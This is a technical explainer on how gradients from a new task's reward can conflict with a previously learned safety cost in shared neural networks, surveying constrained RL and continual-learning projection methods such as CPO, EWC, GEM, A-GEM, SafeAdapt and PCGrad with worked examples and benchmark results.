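# Gradient conflict between new-task rewards and retained cost objectives in shared networks

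## How a new reward can push against an old cost in a shared network

Gradient conflict occurs in neural network training when the small weight change that most improves one objective makes another worse. This matters for safety when the other objective is a limit the network learned to stay within earlier. For example, developers may train an agent to do a job while keeping some cost, such as collisions, spills or speeding, under a limit, and then train the same network on a new job. Ordinary training on the new job does nothing to protect the old limit. Whether the agent still stays under the limit depends on how the two objectives affect the weights they share and on how far below the limit its cost was before the new training.

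*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that learns to turn off a faucet, then push a button, then close a drawer. The same network controls the arm in all three tasks. In each one, a coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the arm should not tip it.

### Policies, rewards and costs

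At each step, an agent of this kind observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns the next state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. Here a neural network computes the policy, so the network's weights determine the action probabilities for each state. Training usually aims to maximise the expected reward, which is the total over an episode, averaged over the episodes the policy might produce. Later rewards normally count for a little less in this total than early ones.

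At each step, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and it should keep the cost low. When the cost has a limit, the problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the task as finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays at or below the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, an agent that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 200 in the tenth has an average cost of 20 and satisfies a limit of 25.

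Most algorithms in this area improve a policy by following the policy gradient, a vector whose entries give the rate at which expected reward changes as each weight moves. The vector points in the direction of fastest increase. The algorithm adds a small multiple of it to the weights, collects fresh episodes and repeats. It has to estimate the gradient from a batch of episodes, because the exact value is an average over everything the agent might do. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a basic estimator in which each reward in an episode multiplies the gradients of the log-probabilities of all the actions up to that point. Over many episodes, this makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. The same calculation with costs in place of rewards gives the gradient of the expected cost.

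Unless a network is built with separate parts for each task, its tasks share weights. The weights that convert the positions of the gripper and button into a movement do the same for the gripper and faucet, so an update computed from button episodes changes what the arm does at the faucet. This often helps. Coursey and colleagues chose three tasks that all require the arm to reach forward and push something, so that skill could carry over from one to the next. But an update that improves one task can also damage behavior on another.

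### Two directions in weight space

Write C for the retained cost, the expected cost on the old task, which should stay under its limit while the agent learns the new one. It is a function of the weights θ. Two vectors then describe the situation at any moment of training:

- the reward direction r, which is the gradient of the new task's expected reward;
- the old-cost direction s, which is minus the gradient of C, and so points the way in which the old cost falls fastest.

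For a very small move v of the weights, a smooth function changes by the inner product of its gradient with v, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than the move itself. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact for reward and cost alike. Take v to be a step of size α along r. The gradient of C is −s, so

C(θ + αr) − C(θ) ≈ −α (r · s).

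Gradient conflict occurs when r · s is negative. The right-hand side is then positive, so a small step that raises the new reward also raises the old cost. The formula is a first-order approximation that holds for very small steps. It leaves out curvature, which can raise the old cost even where r and s do not conflict.

Researchers often report the cosine similarity, which is r · s divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 when the vectors point in opposite directions, through 0 when they are at right angles, to 1 when they point in the same direction. The sign that indicates conflict differs between papers. Fan and colleagues use the gradient of the cost itself, so a positive inner product indicates conflict. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which covers learning under constraints from recorded data, defines two gradients as conflicting when the angle between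 them exceeds 90 degrees. Its cost update adds the cost vector to the weights, so the cost vector corresponds to s. Both papers study reward and cost on a single task. The algebra is the same when the cost belongs to an earlier task, but the measurement is much harder.

In a network with two weights, let r = (4, 0) and s = (−1, 1). The new reward depends only on the first weight and rises with it. The old cost falls when the first weight goes down or the second goes up. The inner product of r and s is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4. Their lengths are 4 and √2, so the cosine is −4 / (4√2), about −0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 135 degrees. A step of 0.1 along r raises the first weight by 0.4 and leaves the second unchanged. By the formula, the old cost rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, while the new reward rises by 0.1 × (r · r) = 1.6.

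Whether that step breaks the old limit depends on the slack, which is the distance between the present cost and the limit. The step raises the old cost by 0.4, so it breaks the limit only if the slack is below 0.4. Suppose the limit is 25. If the old cost is 24.8, the step takes it to 25.2, which breaks the limit. If the old cost is 24, the step takes it to 24.4, and with both gradients unchanged the agent would not cross the limit until the third step. An agent can therefore be in conflict for some time without violating the limit. It can also violate the limit without being in conflict. For example, if the old cost is 30 and the new reward favours caution, each step lowers the cost, but the agent continues to violate the limit until the cost falls to 25.

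The cosine also leaves out the lengths of the gradients. If s shrinks to (−0.01, 0.01), the cosine is still −0.71, but the step raises the old cost by only 0.004. If s has a length of 100 and a cosine with r of only −0.1, the same step of 0.1 raises the cost by 4. Predicting harm from conflict therefore requires the lengths of the vectors, the step size and the slack, as well as the angle. Fan and colleagues write that "gradient geometry is not boundary location" in arguing that methods that choose updates by the angle between gradients do not account for slack.

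One of their theorems suggests that slack, the gap between a policy's cost and the limit, will often be small. It applies to finite problems where every stationary policy (one whose rule does not change over time) is allowed and no policy with the highest possible reward respects the limit. In these problems, every policy that earns the most reward within the limit has a cost exactly equal to it. If the cost were lower, mixing in a little of a higher-reward policy that exceeds the limit would raise the reward while keeping the cost within the limit. The theorem does not fully carry over to neural networks, which may be unable to represent the best policy or may fail to reach it in training. Still, an agent that learned its old task well probably has a cost close to the limit, so it starts the new task with little slack to absorb a conflict.

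Constraint erosion occurs when the retained cost rises above its limit during later training. For language models, the term also covers the loss of trained refusals of harmful requests, although there is usually no written numerical limit in that case.

A single step can improve both objectives even when their gradients conflict. In the example, a small move along (1, 2) raises the new reward, since r · (1, 2) = 4, and lowers the old cost, since s · (1, 2) = 1. Projection methods rely on the fact that such moves exist whenever r and s are not exactly opposed, but an algorithm needs s to find one.

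### Why the old-cost direction is hard to measure

While the agent trains on the new task, estimating r takes almost no extra work, because the agent is already collecting the episodes needed. Those episodes carry no direct information about the cost of the old task. Estimating s requires episodes on the old task that reflect the current policy. Paczolay and colleagues stress that the basic estimator is correct on average only if the data come from the policy whose gradient is being estimated.

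The straightforward remedy is to return the agent to the old task periodically. In a simulator, this takes computing time. On a physical robot, it means running a policy near a full mug when that policy may no longer avoid spilling it, and the old task may no longer be available.

The alternative is to keep old episodes and reweight them, which is called importance weighting. If the present policy would have been twice as likely as the old policy to produce a stored episode, that episode counts double. The weights are easy to compute because the environment's probabilities cancel. Each weight is the product, over the steps of the episode, of the ratio between the new and the old probability of the action taken. Small differences compound in this product, so a handful of episodes dominates the estimate. The arm's episodes last 500 steps, so an episode's weight is about 145 if the present policy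 is one per cent more likely to take each recorded action, and about 0.007 if it is one per cent less likely.

The variance of these weights can even be infinite. Paczolay and colleagues give a one-step example in which the policy draws its action from a bell curve with a fixed centre. The variance is infinite when the present policy's spread is at least √2 (about 1.41) times that of the policy that gathered the data. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of a standard estimator can grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. Defensive importance sampling bounds the variance by drawing episodes from a mixture of policies that includes the present one. For a retained cost, that means running the present policy on the old task again.

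So reweighting works best just after the switch, when the policy has hardly changed, and worst late in training, when it is most useful to know whether the old limit still holds. Noise is a problem even with fresh data from the old task. In the two-weight example, the sign of r · s depends only on the first entry of s, whose true value is −1. If the estimate of that entry has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, it has the wrong sign about 31 per cent of the time, making the conflict look like agreement.

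### The arm and the coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues used the mug benchmark, which they call Safe Continual World, to test whether existing algorithms can stay within a cost limit while still performing earlier tasks. The arm trains on the faucet, the button and the drawer for 2 million steps each, then repeats the sequence once. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side gives a cost of 90. The mug's position varies randomly between episodes, and the agent observes it. Tipping the mug does not end the episode. The researchers ran each algorithm with five random seeds and signaled each task change to it.

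Coursey and colleagues set the cost limit to 25 for the algorithms that take one. They took the figure from an existing benchmark with a running robot and kept it for the mug because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees tolerable. But these algorithms apply the limit to the total cost of an episode, so over 500 steps it allows an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees. If the code applied the limit this way, it was far stricter than their stated reason implies, which may partly explain why two of the algorithms that enforce it had success rates of only 12 and 1 per cent.

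Four of the algorithms matter here. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard policy-gradient method that keeps each update small and ignores cost altogether.

At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, looks for the step with the largest first-order gain in reward that keeps the first-order rise in cost within the slack and the new policy close to the present one. It measures closeness by KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If no step meets both conditions, CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost. In the two-weight example with a slack of 0.4, CPO's cost condition would permit a step of at most 0.1 along r. However, CPO limits the cost only on the current task, because it estimates its gradients and slack from episodes that the present policy has just produced. Once the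 arm moves on to the button, those estimates no longer include the cost at the faucet.

PPO+EWC adds elastic weight consolidation, a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced to stop networks from losing old skills. After the old task it stores the weights θ* and an importance F for each of them, and during the new task it adds a penalty to the loss:

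Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

The importances come from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's outputs change as the weights move. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the start of the new task θ equals θ*, so the penalty has zero gradient and the first step follows r alone. The penalty's gradient then grows as the weights move away from θ*. In the two-weight example, with λF = 10 for the first weight, the penalty balances r once the weight has moved by 0.4, and by then the old cost has risen by 0.4. The formula includes neither the cost nor the slack. Elastic weight consolidation preserves the old behaviour, so it preserves safety only to the extent that this behaviour was safe.

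Coursey and colleagues therefore propose Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the cost from the reward before applying the same penalty. The agent should then learn safe behavior that the penalty can preserve. The table shows means and standard deviations. "Total cost" is the sum of the costs incurred while training on a task, divided by the number of visits to that task.

| Algorithm | Success rate | Total cost, average of the three tasks | Total cost, button task |
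|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 112,210 ± 245,724 | 4,296 ± 6,958 |
| CPO | 0.85 ± 0.24 | 68,818 ± 92,071 | 8,388 ± 14,744 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.88 ± 0.17 | 130,253 ± 207,225 | 39,557 ± 77,616 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 ± 0.24 | 25,014 ± 23,110 | 42,172 ± 30,739 |

CPO completed nearly as many tasks as plain PPO at about 60 per cent of the cost. PPO+EWC kept its success rate but had the highest average cost of the four methods, as expected, because it never learned to avoid the mug. Its high cost is therefore not evidence of erosion. Safe EWC cut the cost to about a third of CPO's but mostly stopped completing the tasks, succeeding in 3 per cent of attempts on the faucet and 0 per cent on the drawer. With five seeds and standard deviations often larger than the means, only the large differences in success rate deserve much confidence.

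In the finding closest to gradient conflict, CPO's cost spiked when the arm first switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned. Safe EWC showed no such spikes. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO "catastrophically forgets its adherence to safety constraints" when the reward changes. But over the whole of its button training, Safe EWC accumulated about five times as much cost as CPO, with a success rate of 39 per cent against CPO's 100. CPO tipped the mug at the switch and then recovered. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, had the lowest button cost of the four methods, so reward and cost may hardly have competed on that task.

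Their other two benchmarks have a more direct trade-off. A simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" earn reward for running and incur cost above a speed limit, and they lose or regain legs every million steps. The cost rule never changes, yet the algorithms they plotted all broke the limit more often at the start of a new phase. Safe EWC did well on these benchmarks. On the cheetah, it had a lower total cost than CPO (393 against 496) and a slightly higher reward. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), an earlier study by three members of the same group, found on similar robots that a variant of elastic weight consolidation broke the speed limits and that CPO forgot earlier tasks.

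The mug study cannot show how much of this is gradient conflict, because Coursey and colleagues report rewards and costs but no gradients. Nobody knows whether r · s was negative at the switches, or whether the spikes were higher in runs where it was. Researchers can record such angles when reward and cost belong to the same task. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on learning under strict safety limits, reports the angles between policy updates and the reward and cost gradients. CPO's updates were often at 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient. For a retained cost, researchers would also have to collect episodes on the old task.

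The spikes may also come from unfamiliar situations rather than forgetting. When the arm first meets the button, its weights are still those from faucet training. Until the first button update, a high cost cannot come from new training overwriting the caution it learned earlier. More likely, the arm is in situations it has never seen, and the caution it learned around the faucet does not extend to them. The spike on the second visit is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the arm had trained on the button and then on two other tasks. But costs logged during renewed training only roughly indicate what the agent retained. A cleaner test is to freeze the network after new training, return it to the old task and count the violations.

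Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, ran that test in small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross ice without falling into holes, whose positions then change. Before the new training, all ten agents (one per random seed) crossed the original lake safely. After ordinary PPO training on the new layout, the share of safe crossings on the original lake fell to 0.10; with elastic weight consolidation, it fell to 0.60. After ordinary training, the agents still chose a safe action in 88 per cent of the squares where a wrong move could be fatal, but one bad choice on the usual route ends a crossing. In a second grid world, with poisoned apples to avoid, the agents also lost some safe choices, but their actual paths stayed safe. Safety on an old task can therefore erode through new training alone, and elastic weight consolidation reduces the loss without preventing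 it. These grid worlds mark single moves as unsafe rather than limiting average cost, and *SafeAdapt* also reports no angles between gradients.

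## Gradient episodic memory: old objectives as limits on each update

Elastic weight consolidation penalises a change to an important weight whether that change would raise the old cost or lower it. Gradient episodic memory instead compares each update with the gradient of the old objective and alters the update only when the two conflict. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) developed the method in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* for image classifiers that learn a series of tasks and see each training example once.

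Their method, GEM, stores some examples from every task. While the network learns a new task, its average loss (a measure of prediction error) on each earlier task's stored examples may fall but must not rise above its level when the new task began. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected two simpler uses of the memory. They expected the network to overfit the stored examples if it trained on them directly, and holding the old predictions fixed would have prevented any improvement on old tasks.

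### From a limit on the loss to a limit on the step

GEM makes this requirement practical with two simplifications. First, it allows no single update to raise any old loss, which is stricter but removes the need to keep a copy of the old network. Second, it checks this condition to first order, using inner products. The check is reliable only if the loss is close to linear over one step and the stored examples represent the old tasks well.

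For rewards and costs, let sₖ be the direction that lowers the k-th old cost fastest. GEM chooses the update v closest to r that raises none of the old costs to first order:

minimise ½‖v − r‖² over v, subject to v · sₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k.

If r already meets every condition, v is simply r. Otherwise this is a quadratic program with one unknown per weight, which meant 1.1 million unknowns for one of their networks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato solve the equivalent dual problem, which has one unknown per old task. The solution always has the form r + Σ uₖsₖ with no uₖ below zero, so it is enough to find how much of each old-cost direction to add. With the sₖ as the rows of a matrix S, the dual is

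minimise ½ uᵀSSᵀu + uᵀSr over u ≥ 0, and then v = r + Sᵀu.

(The published derivation has a minus sign in front of the matrix of old gradients. That sign would reverse the constraints, and the dual gives the right update only without it.)

With a single old cost, the solution has a closed form:

v = r − (r · s / s · s) s if r · s < 0, and v = r otherwise.

This projection is one-sided because it changes only r, whereas the two-sided projection in PCGrad changes both gradients. In the two-weight example, r = (4, 0) and s = (−1, 1), so r · s = −4 and s · s = 2. The formula adds 2s to r and gives v = (2, 2). Since s · v = 0, a small step along v leaves the old cost unchanged to first order. The reward gain is proportional to r · v = 8, compared with r · r = 16 for the original step, so half of the gain remains. In general, the share that remains is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between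 r and s. It is 19 per cent at a cosine of −0.9 and zero for exactly opposed gradients.

The projection does not depend on how far the old cost is from its limit. If the cost is 10 and the limit is 25, the projection still removes half of the reward gain to prevent a harmless increase. If the cost is already 30, the projection keeps it at about 30 instead of bringing it down.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that adding a small constant to each uₖ favoured updates that improved old tasks. Adding 0.5 in the example changes v to (1.5, 2.5). A step of 0.1 then lowers the old cost by 0.1 and raises the new reward by 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the plain projection. For a safety limit, this margin would leave some room for curvature and for errors in s.

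In a series of 20 tasks, each showing handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.86, against 0.55 for elastic weight consolidation and 0.53 for ordinary training. Accuracy on earlier tasks rose slightly as the network learned later ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, shrinking the memory from 5,120 images to 200 lowered GEM's accuracy from 0.654 to 0.487.

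### One averaged constraint

GEM computes a gradient for every old task at every step. In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) replaced these with a single constraint. Their method, Averaged GEM or A-GEM, uses the average gradient over a random batch drawn from the memories of all old tasks. The closed form above then applies with that average in place of s, so A-GEM does not need to solve a quadratic program. Chaudhry and colleagues report a speed-up of about 100 times, but the speed-up calculated from their listed training times is a factor of 7 on digits and 12 on CIFAR-100.

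On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, A-GEM's average accuracy was 62.3 per cent, close to GEM's 61.2 and well above the 42.9 of ordinary training. But A-GEM protects only average performance on the old tasks, so one of them can get worse while others improve. On the stored images, the largest drop in accuracy on any one task was 5 percentage points under GEM and 15 under A-GEM. On test images, the largest drops were 14 and 15 points. GEM therefore protected individual tasks better than A-GEM on the images in its memory, but barely better on new images from the same tasks.

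### Orthogonal projection blocks helpful changes too

Related methods store directions in weight space that mattered to old tasks and remove all movement along them. If the stored directions are perpendicular unit vectors that form the columns of a matrix M, the update is v = r − MMᵀr. For r = (4, 0) and a stored direction along s, this gives (2, 2), the same as GEM.

The results differ when the new task helps the old one. Suppose r is (−4, 0), so that a step of 0.1 along it would lower the old cost by 0.4. GEM does not change this update. Orthogonal projection changes it to (−2, −2), which removes the whole reduction in cost and half of the reward gain. However, orthogonal projection does not require knowing which way along a direction is harmful, and some versions need no old data during new training.

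Gradient projection memory is one such version. It records the inputs that each layer receives on an old task and stores the directions that account for most of them. A weight change at right angles to an old input leaves the layer's response to that input unchanged, so the method allows only changes at right angles to the stored directions. This preserves old behaviour, safe or unsafe, much as elastic weight consolidation does. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, argue that blocking every stored direction fully is too restrictive. They give each direction an importance λ between 0 and 1 and keep a share 1 − λ of the movement along it. With λ = 0.75 in the example, r becomes (2.5, 1.5), and a step of 0.1 raises the old cost by 0.1. On image tasks and a series of six Atari games, scaling performed better than full projection. However, λ depends on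 how strongly old inputs point in a direction, and a direction with small inputs could still strongly affect a cost.

Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, note that orthogonal methods struggle or break down when different tasks have similar inputs, because this leaves little room for new learning. An arm that reaches past a mug in every task would probably face this problem.

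### Replacing stored examples with a retained cost

GEM suits image classification because a stored photograph keeps its correct label, so the network's exact loss on it can be computed however much the weights have changed. A stored robot episode becomes less representative of the policy's behavior as the policy changes, and importance weighting corrects for this less and less reliably.

GEM also assumes that its memory represents the old task, but a safe policy produces a poor memory for this. If the arm never touched the mug in any stored episode, every cost is zero, and so is the basic policy-gradient estimate of s. GEM then has nothing to project the next update against, even if that update will send the arm into the mug. A usable memory would have to include accidents or near misses, or a separately learned model that predicts cost.

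Noise in the estimate of s weakens the projection even when the sign of r · s is right. If the two-weight example had many more weights that affected neither the reward nor the cost, the true s would be zero at those weights, but an estimate from a limited number of episodes would not be. If this noise is three times as long as s and the first two entries are exactly right, r · s is still −4, but the squared length in the denominator rises from 2 to 20. The projection now adds only 0.2 times the estimated direction. The first two entries of v are (3.8, 0.2), so a step of 0.1 raises the old cost by 0.36, compared with 0.40 without any projection. The update looks safe because it is at right angles to the estimated s, but 90 per cent of the increase in cost remains. Noise of this size is plausible because a network has far more weights than a batch has episodes.

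Averaging can also hide a conflict with one of several old costs. Suppose the first has s₁ = (−1, 1) and the second has s₂ = (3, 0). Their average is (1, 0.5), which agrees with r = (4, 0), so A-GEM leaves r unchanged. A step of 0.1 then lowers the second cost by 1.2 but raises the first by 0.4, which breaks the first cost's limit if its slack was 0.2. GEM would detect the conflict and choose (2, 2). Costs in different units make this worse, because the one with the longest gradient dominates the average. Fewer collisions do not make up for more spills if each has its own limit, so separate constraints fit the problem better despite the extra computation.

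These difficulties shrink when a constraint can be evaluated on the network's current output. Song and Lee (2024), in *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints*, adapted A-GEM to language tasks with rules of this kind. In one artificial translation task, the output must contain exactly three times as many b's as the input. They projected the gradient of the ordinary training loss against a running average of the rule's gradient, and also tried the reverse and a two-sided version. Projection gave the best combined scores for accuracy and rule-following. But their setup had two advantages that a retained cost usually lacks: the networks learned the task and the rule together, and checking the rule required no return to an earlier environment.

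### A-GEM on a robot arm

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) tested A-GEM on a simulated robot arm. The arm trained on ten tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, for a million steps each, then repeated the sequence. The tasks had no cost objectives, so the benchmark measures loss of skill, not safety. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in success rate from the end of training on a task to the end of the whole sequence. Forward transfer compares how quickly the arm learned each task with learning it from scratch, and negative values mean slower learning.

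| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Replay of all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet (freezes some weights for each task) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Training with A-GEM led to almost as much forgetting as training with no protection against it. Wołczyk and colleagues tried larger batches for both the new and the old gradients, but no setting performed significantly better.

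They suggest two explanations. The first is that A-GEM and replay acted on both the actor network, which chooses actions, and the critic network, which estimates future reward. Most of the other methods protected only the actor and let the critic adapt freely. In a separate test, protecting the critic badly hurt the performance of elastic weight consolidation. The second explanation is that gradients in reinforcement learning vary too much between batches for A-GEM's first-order check to be reliable.

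The table fits the second explanation better. A constrained critic should make new tasks harder to learn, and replay, which also constrains the critic, did learn them very slowly. A-GEM learned new tasks nearly as fast as ordinary training and then forgot them, as expected if the projection barely changed the updates. The optimiser may also have contributed, because Wołczyk and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. If the projection comes before this rescaling, the final step may conflict with s again. For example, halving the second entry of (2, 2) gives (2, 1), which raises the old cost.

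These results are five years old, but forgetting on robot tasks remains a problem. *Continual World* inspired the tasks in *CRoSS* (2026), a suite with more realistic physics. Standard reinforcement learning methods still showed strong forgetting when trained on the *CRoSS* tasks in sequence.

Even on images, where gradients are less noisy, the projection may add little to simpler methods. According to Hess and colleagues, replay, which trains on stored and new examples together, consistently achieves better final performance than GEM or A-GEM. They suspect that GEM uses its memory inefficiently, because it only restrains updates with stored examples and never trains on them to improve the old tasks. When they added A-GEM's projection to replay, neither the final accuracy nor the lowest accuracy during training changed significantly on any of four image benchmarks. GEM's separate constraints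 raised accuracy on rotated digits from 91.9 to 93.7 per cent, but cut it on one version of CIFAR-100 from 48.6 to 23.9 per cent.

Their experiments are also relevant to the cost spikes that Coursey and colleagues saw at task switches. Even when the network kept training on all the old data, its accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply at a switch and then recovered. A brief drop matters little for a photo classifier, but an agent with a cost limit could violate that limit until it recovers.

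### SafeAdapt: a certified region instead of a gradient check

In SafeAdapt, published in April 2026, Anisimov and colleagues compute a region of weight space in which every policy is safe on the old task, then keep all later training inside it. This avoids estimating s.

They start from a function that labels an action as unsafe in a given state if it could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as a hole in the ice. They use it to list every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions there. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every listed state.

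Requiring the most probable action to be safe is awkward to optimise, so the method uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability exceeds m/(m + 1), the most probable action must be safe. With three safe actions, for example, the threshold is 0.75. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability over 0.25, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 0.25. The test is cautious, since many safe policies fail it.

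Anisimov and colleagues then look for the largest box around the old weights in which every policy passes, where a box gives each weight its own permitted range. They check a box with interval bound propagation, which carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to produce guaranteed bounds on its outputs. They call the result a Rashomon set. During new training, they apply an ordinary PPO update, then move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge. If the first weight in the two-weight example may change by at most 0.3, a step that would move it by 0.4 stops at 0.3. Like orthogonal projection, the box limits movement in both directions, so it can also block changes that would make the old task safer.

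Unlike GEM's check, which holds only for a very small step, the certificate holds for the whole update. Anisimov and colleagues prove that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every listed state, so the agent stays safe on the old task after every update. The proof requires a finite set of states and actions, at least one safe action in each dangerous state, an old policy that passes the probability test, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. An agent that samples its actions could still pick an unsafe one. The certificate also covers only the old task, and it does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that performs either task well.

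In the two grid worlds, SafeAdapt's agents stayed perfectly safe on the old task, as the theorem requires. On Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt solved the new layout in all ten runs, as did ordinary training and elastic weight consolidation. It also kept an average reward of 0.90 on the old layout, compared with 0.30 for elastic weight consolidation and 0 for ordinary training. In the apple world, it matched ordinary training on the new task, but its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. It remained safe on larger versions of Frozen Lake, with a modest drop in new-task performance on the 8 × 8 grid.

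These results come from small worlds in which a program can list every dangerous state. The coffee mug's position is continuous, so no program can make such a list for it. A limit on average tilt also does not classify individual actions as safe or unsafe, so SafeAdapt's guarantee does not yet cover retained costs of that kind.

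## PCGrad: removing the opposing part of each gradient

PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients") alters both the new task's update and the old-cost direction, whereas GEM alters only the update. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* for training on several tasks at once, where no task is older or more important than the others. It can also protect a retained cost, but only if the agent keeps returning to the old task for fresh estimates of s.

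### The algorithm

Yu and colleagues set out the procedure as two nested loops:

1. Compute the gradient of every objective in the batch, and make a working copy of each.
2. Take one working copy, a, and go through the other objectives in random order.
3. For each of them, take its original gradient b. If a · b is negative, replace a with a − (a · b / b · b) b. Otherwise leave a alone.
4. Once every copy has been through steps 2 and 3, add the copies together and pass the sum to the optimiser.

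In the two-weight example, r = (4, 0) becomes (2, 2), the same as under GEM. The old-cost direction s = (−1, 1) becomes (−1, 1) + 0.25 × (4, 0) = (0, 1). The update is their sum, (2, 3). The table compares the first-order effects of this update and some alternatives, each with a step of 0.1.

| Update | Vector | Change in new reward | Change in old cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward direction alone | (4, 0) | +1.6 | +0.4 |
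| Plain sum of r and s | (3, 1) | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| One-sided projection | (2, 2) | +0.8 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Projected r plus the whole of s | (1, 3) | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The plain sum still raises the old cost because r is nearly three times as long as s. PCGrad improves both objectives. It increases the reward as much as the one-sided projection does, because the trimmed s is perpendicular to r and adding it doesn't change the reward to first order. With two objectives, the PCGrad update never conflicts with either one.

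With three or more objectives this guarantee fails, because a later projection can undo an earlier one. Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, give an example with the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1). Suppose PCGrad compares the first gradient with the third and then with the second. The first projection gives (0.8, −0.4), which is at right angles to the third gradient but conflicts with the second. The next projection gives (0.8, 0), which conflicts with the third again. Averaged over the random orders, the final update is (0.6, 0), which harms the third objective. The example is extreme, since every possible step harms at least one of the three objectives. But *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that PCGrad has no guarantee for three or more objectives in general, because it goes through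 the other gradients only once. A variant called PCGrad+ repeats the projections, but its result still depends on the order.

Randomising the order stops any one objective from always having the last projection. In a test with 50 robot tasks, Yu and colleagues found that a random order performed significantly better than a fixed one.

### What symmetry costs

PCGrad trims both the old-cost direction s and the reward direction r. Trimming removes the same share of s's cost reduction as of r's reward gain, which is half in the example. The cost therefore falls most slowly when the conflict is sharpest.

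Suppose the old cost is 30 and the limit is 25. If the gradients stay the same, PCGrad needs 50 steps of 0.1 to reach the limit. The update in the table's last row, which does not project s, needs 25 steps but increases the reward half as much per step. If r and s point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and training stops with the cost still at 30. Yu and colleagues point out that gradients estimated from random batches will hardly ever be exactly opposed, but at a cosine of −0.99 only 2 per cent of the cost reduction remains.

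Like GEM, PCGrad ignores the slack. The cost's units also act as a hidden weight. Measuring the mug's tilt in tenths of a degree makes s ten times as long. The projected r is still (2, 2), but the projected s becomes (0, 10) and the update becomes (2, 12), which mostly reduces the cost. PCGrad makes sense for equally important tasks whose losses share a scale. For a safety limit, the developer would have to set the priority through the choice of units.

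### The three conditions and the theorems

Yu and colleagues do not consider conflict harmful in itself. The plain sum is, after all, the right direction for improving the total. They blame a combination of three conditions, which they call the "tragic triad":

- the gradients conflict;
- one gradient is much longer than the other and dominates the sum;
- the objective curves strongly along the update.

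High curvature can make a step of realistic length help the dominant task less, and harm the other task more, than expected from the gradients.

The first PCGrad theorem covers two convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). If the gradient of the total loss changes at a rate of at most L and the step size is at most 1/L, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the total or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. Neural network losses are not convex, and a weaker version of the theorem guarantees only that PCGrad reaches a point where the total is almost flat or the gradients are opposed. For more than two tasks, the proof also assumes that the PCGrad update stays within 60 degrees of the plain sum of the gradients. None of these results covers cost limits, and a cost can be well above its limit at the minimum of the total loss.

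The second theorem drops convexity and compares a single PCGrad step with a single ordinary step. Write φ for the angle between the gradients g₁ and g₂, and let ℓ be a lower bound on the curvature along the ordinary step, with ℓ no larger than L. Define

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²) and ξ = (1 − cos² φ) ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖².

Φ is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as one grows much longer than the other. A PCGrad step gives a total loss no higher than an ordinary gradient step would if cos φ ≤ −Φ, ℓ ≥ ξL, and the step size is at least 2/(ℓ − ξL).

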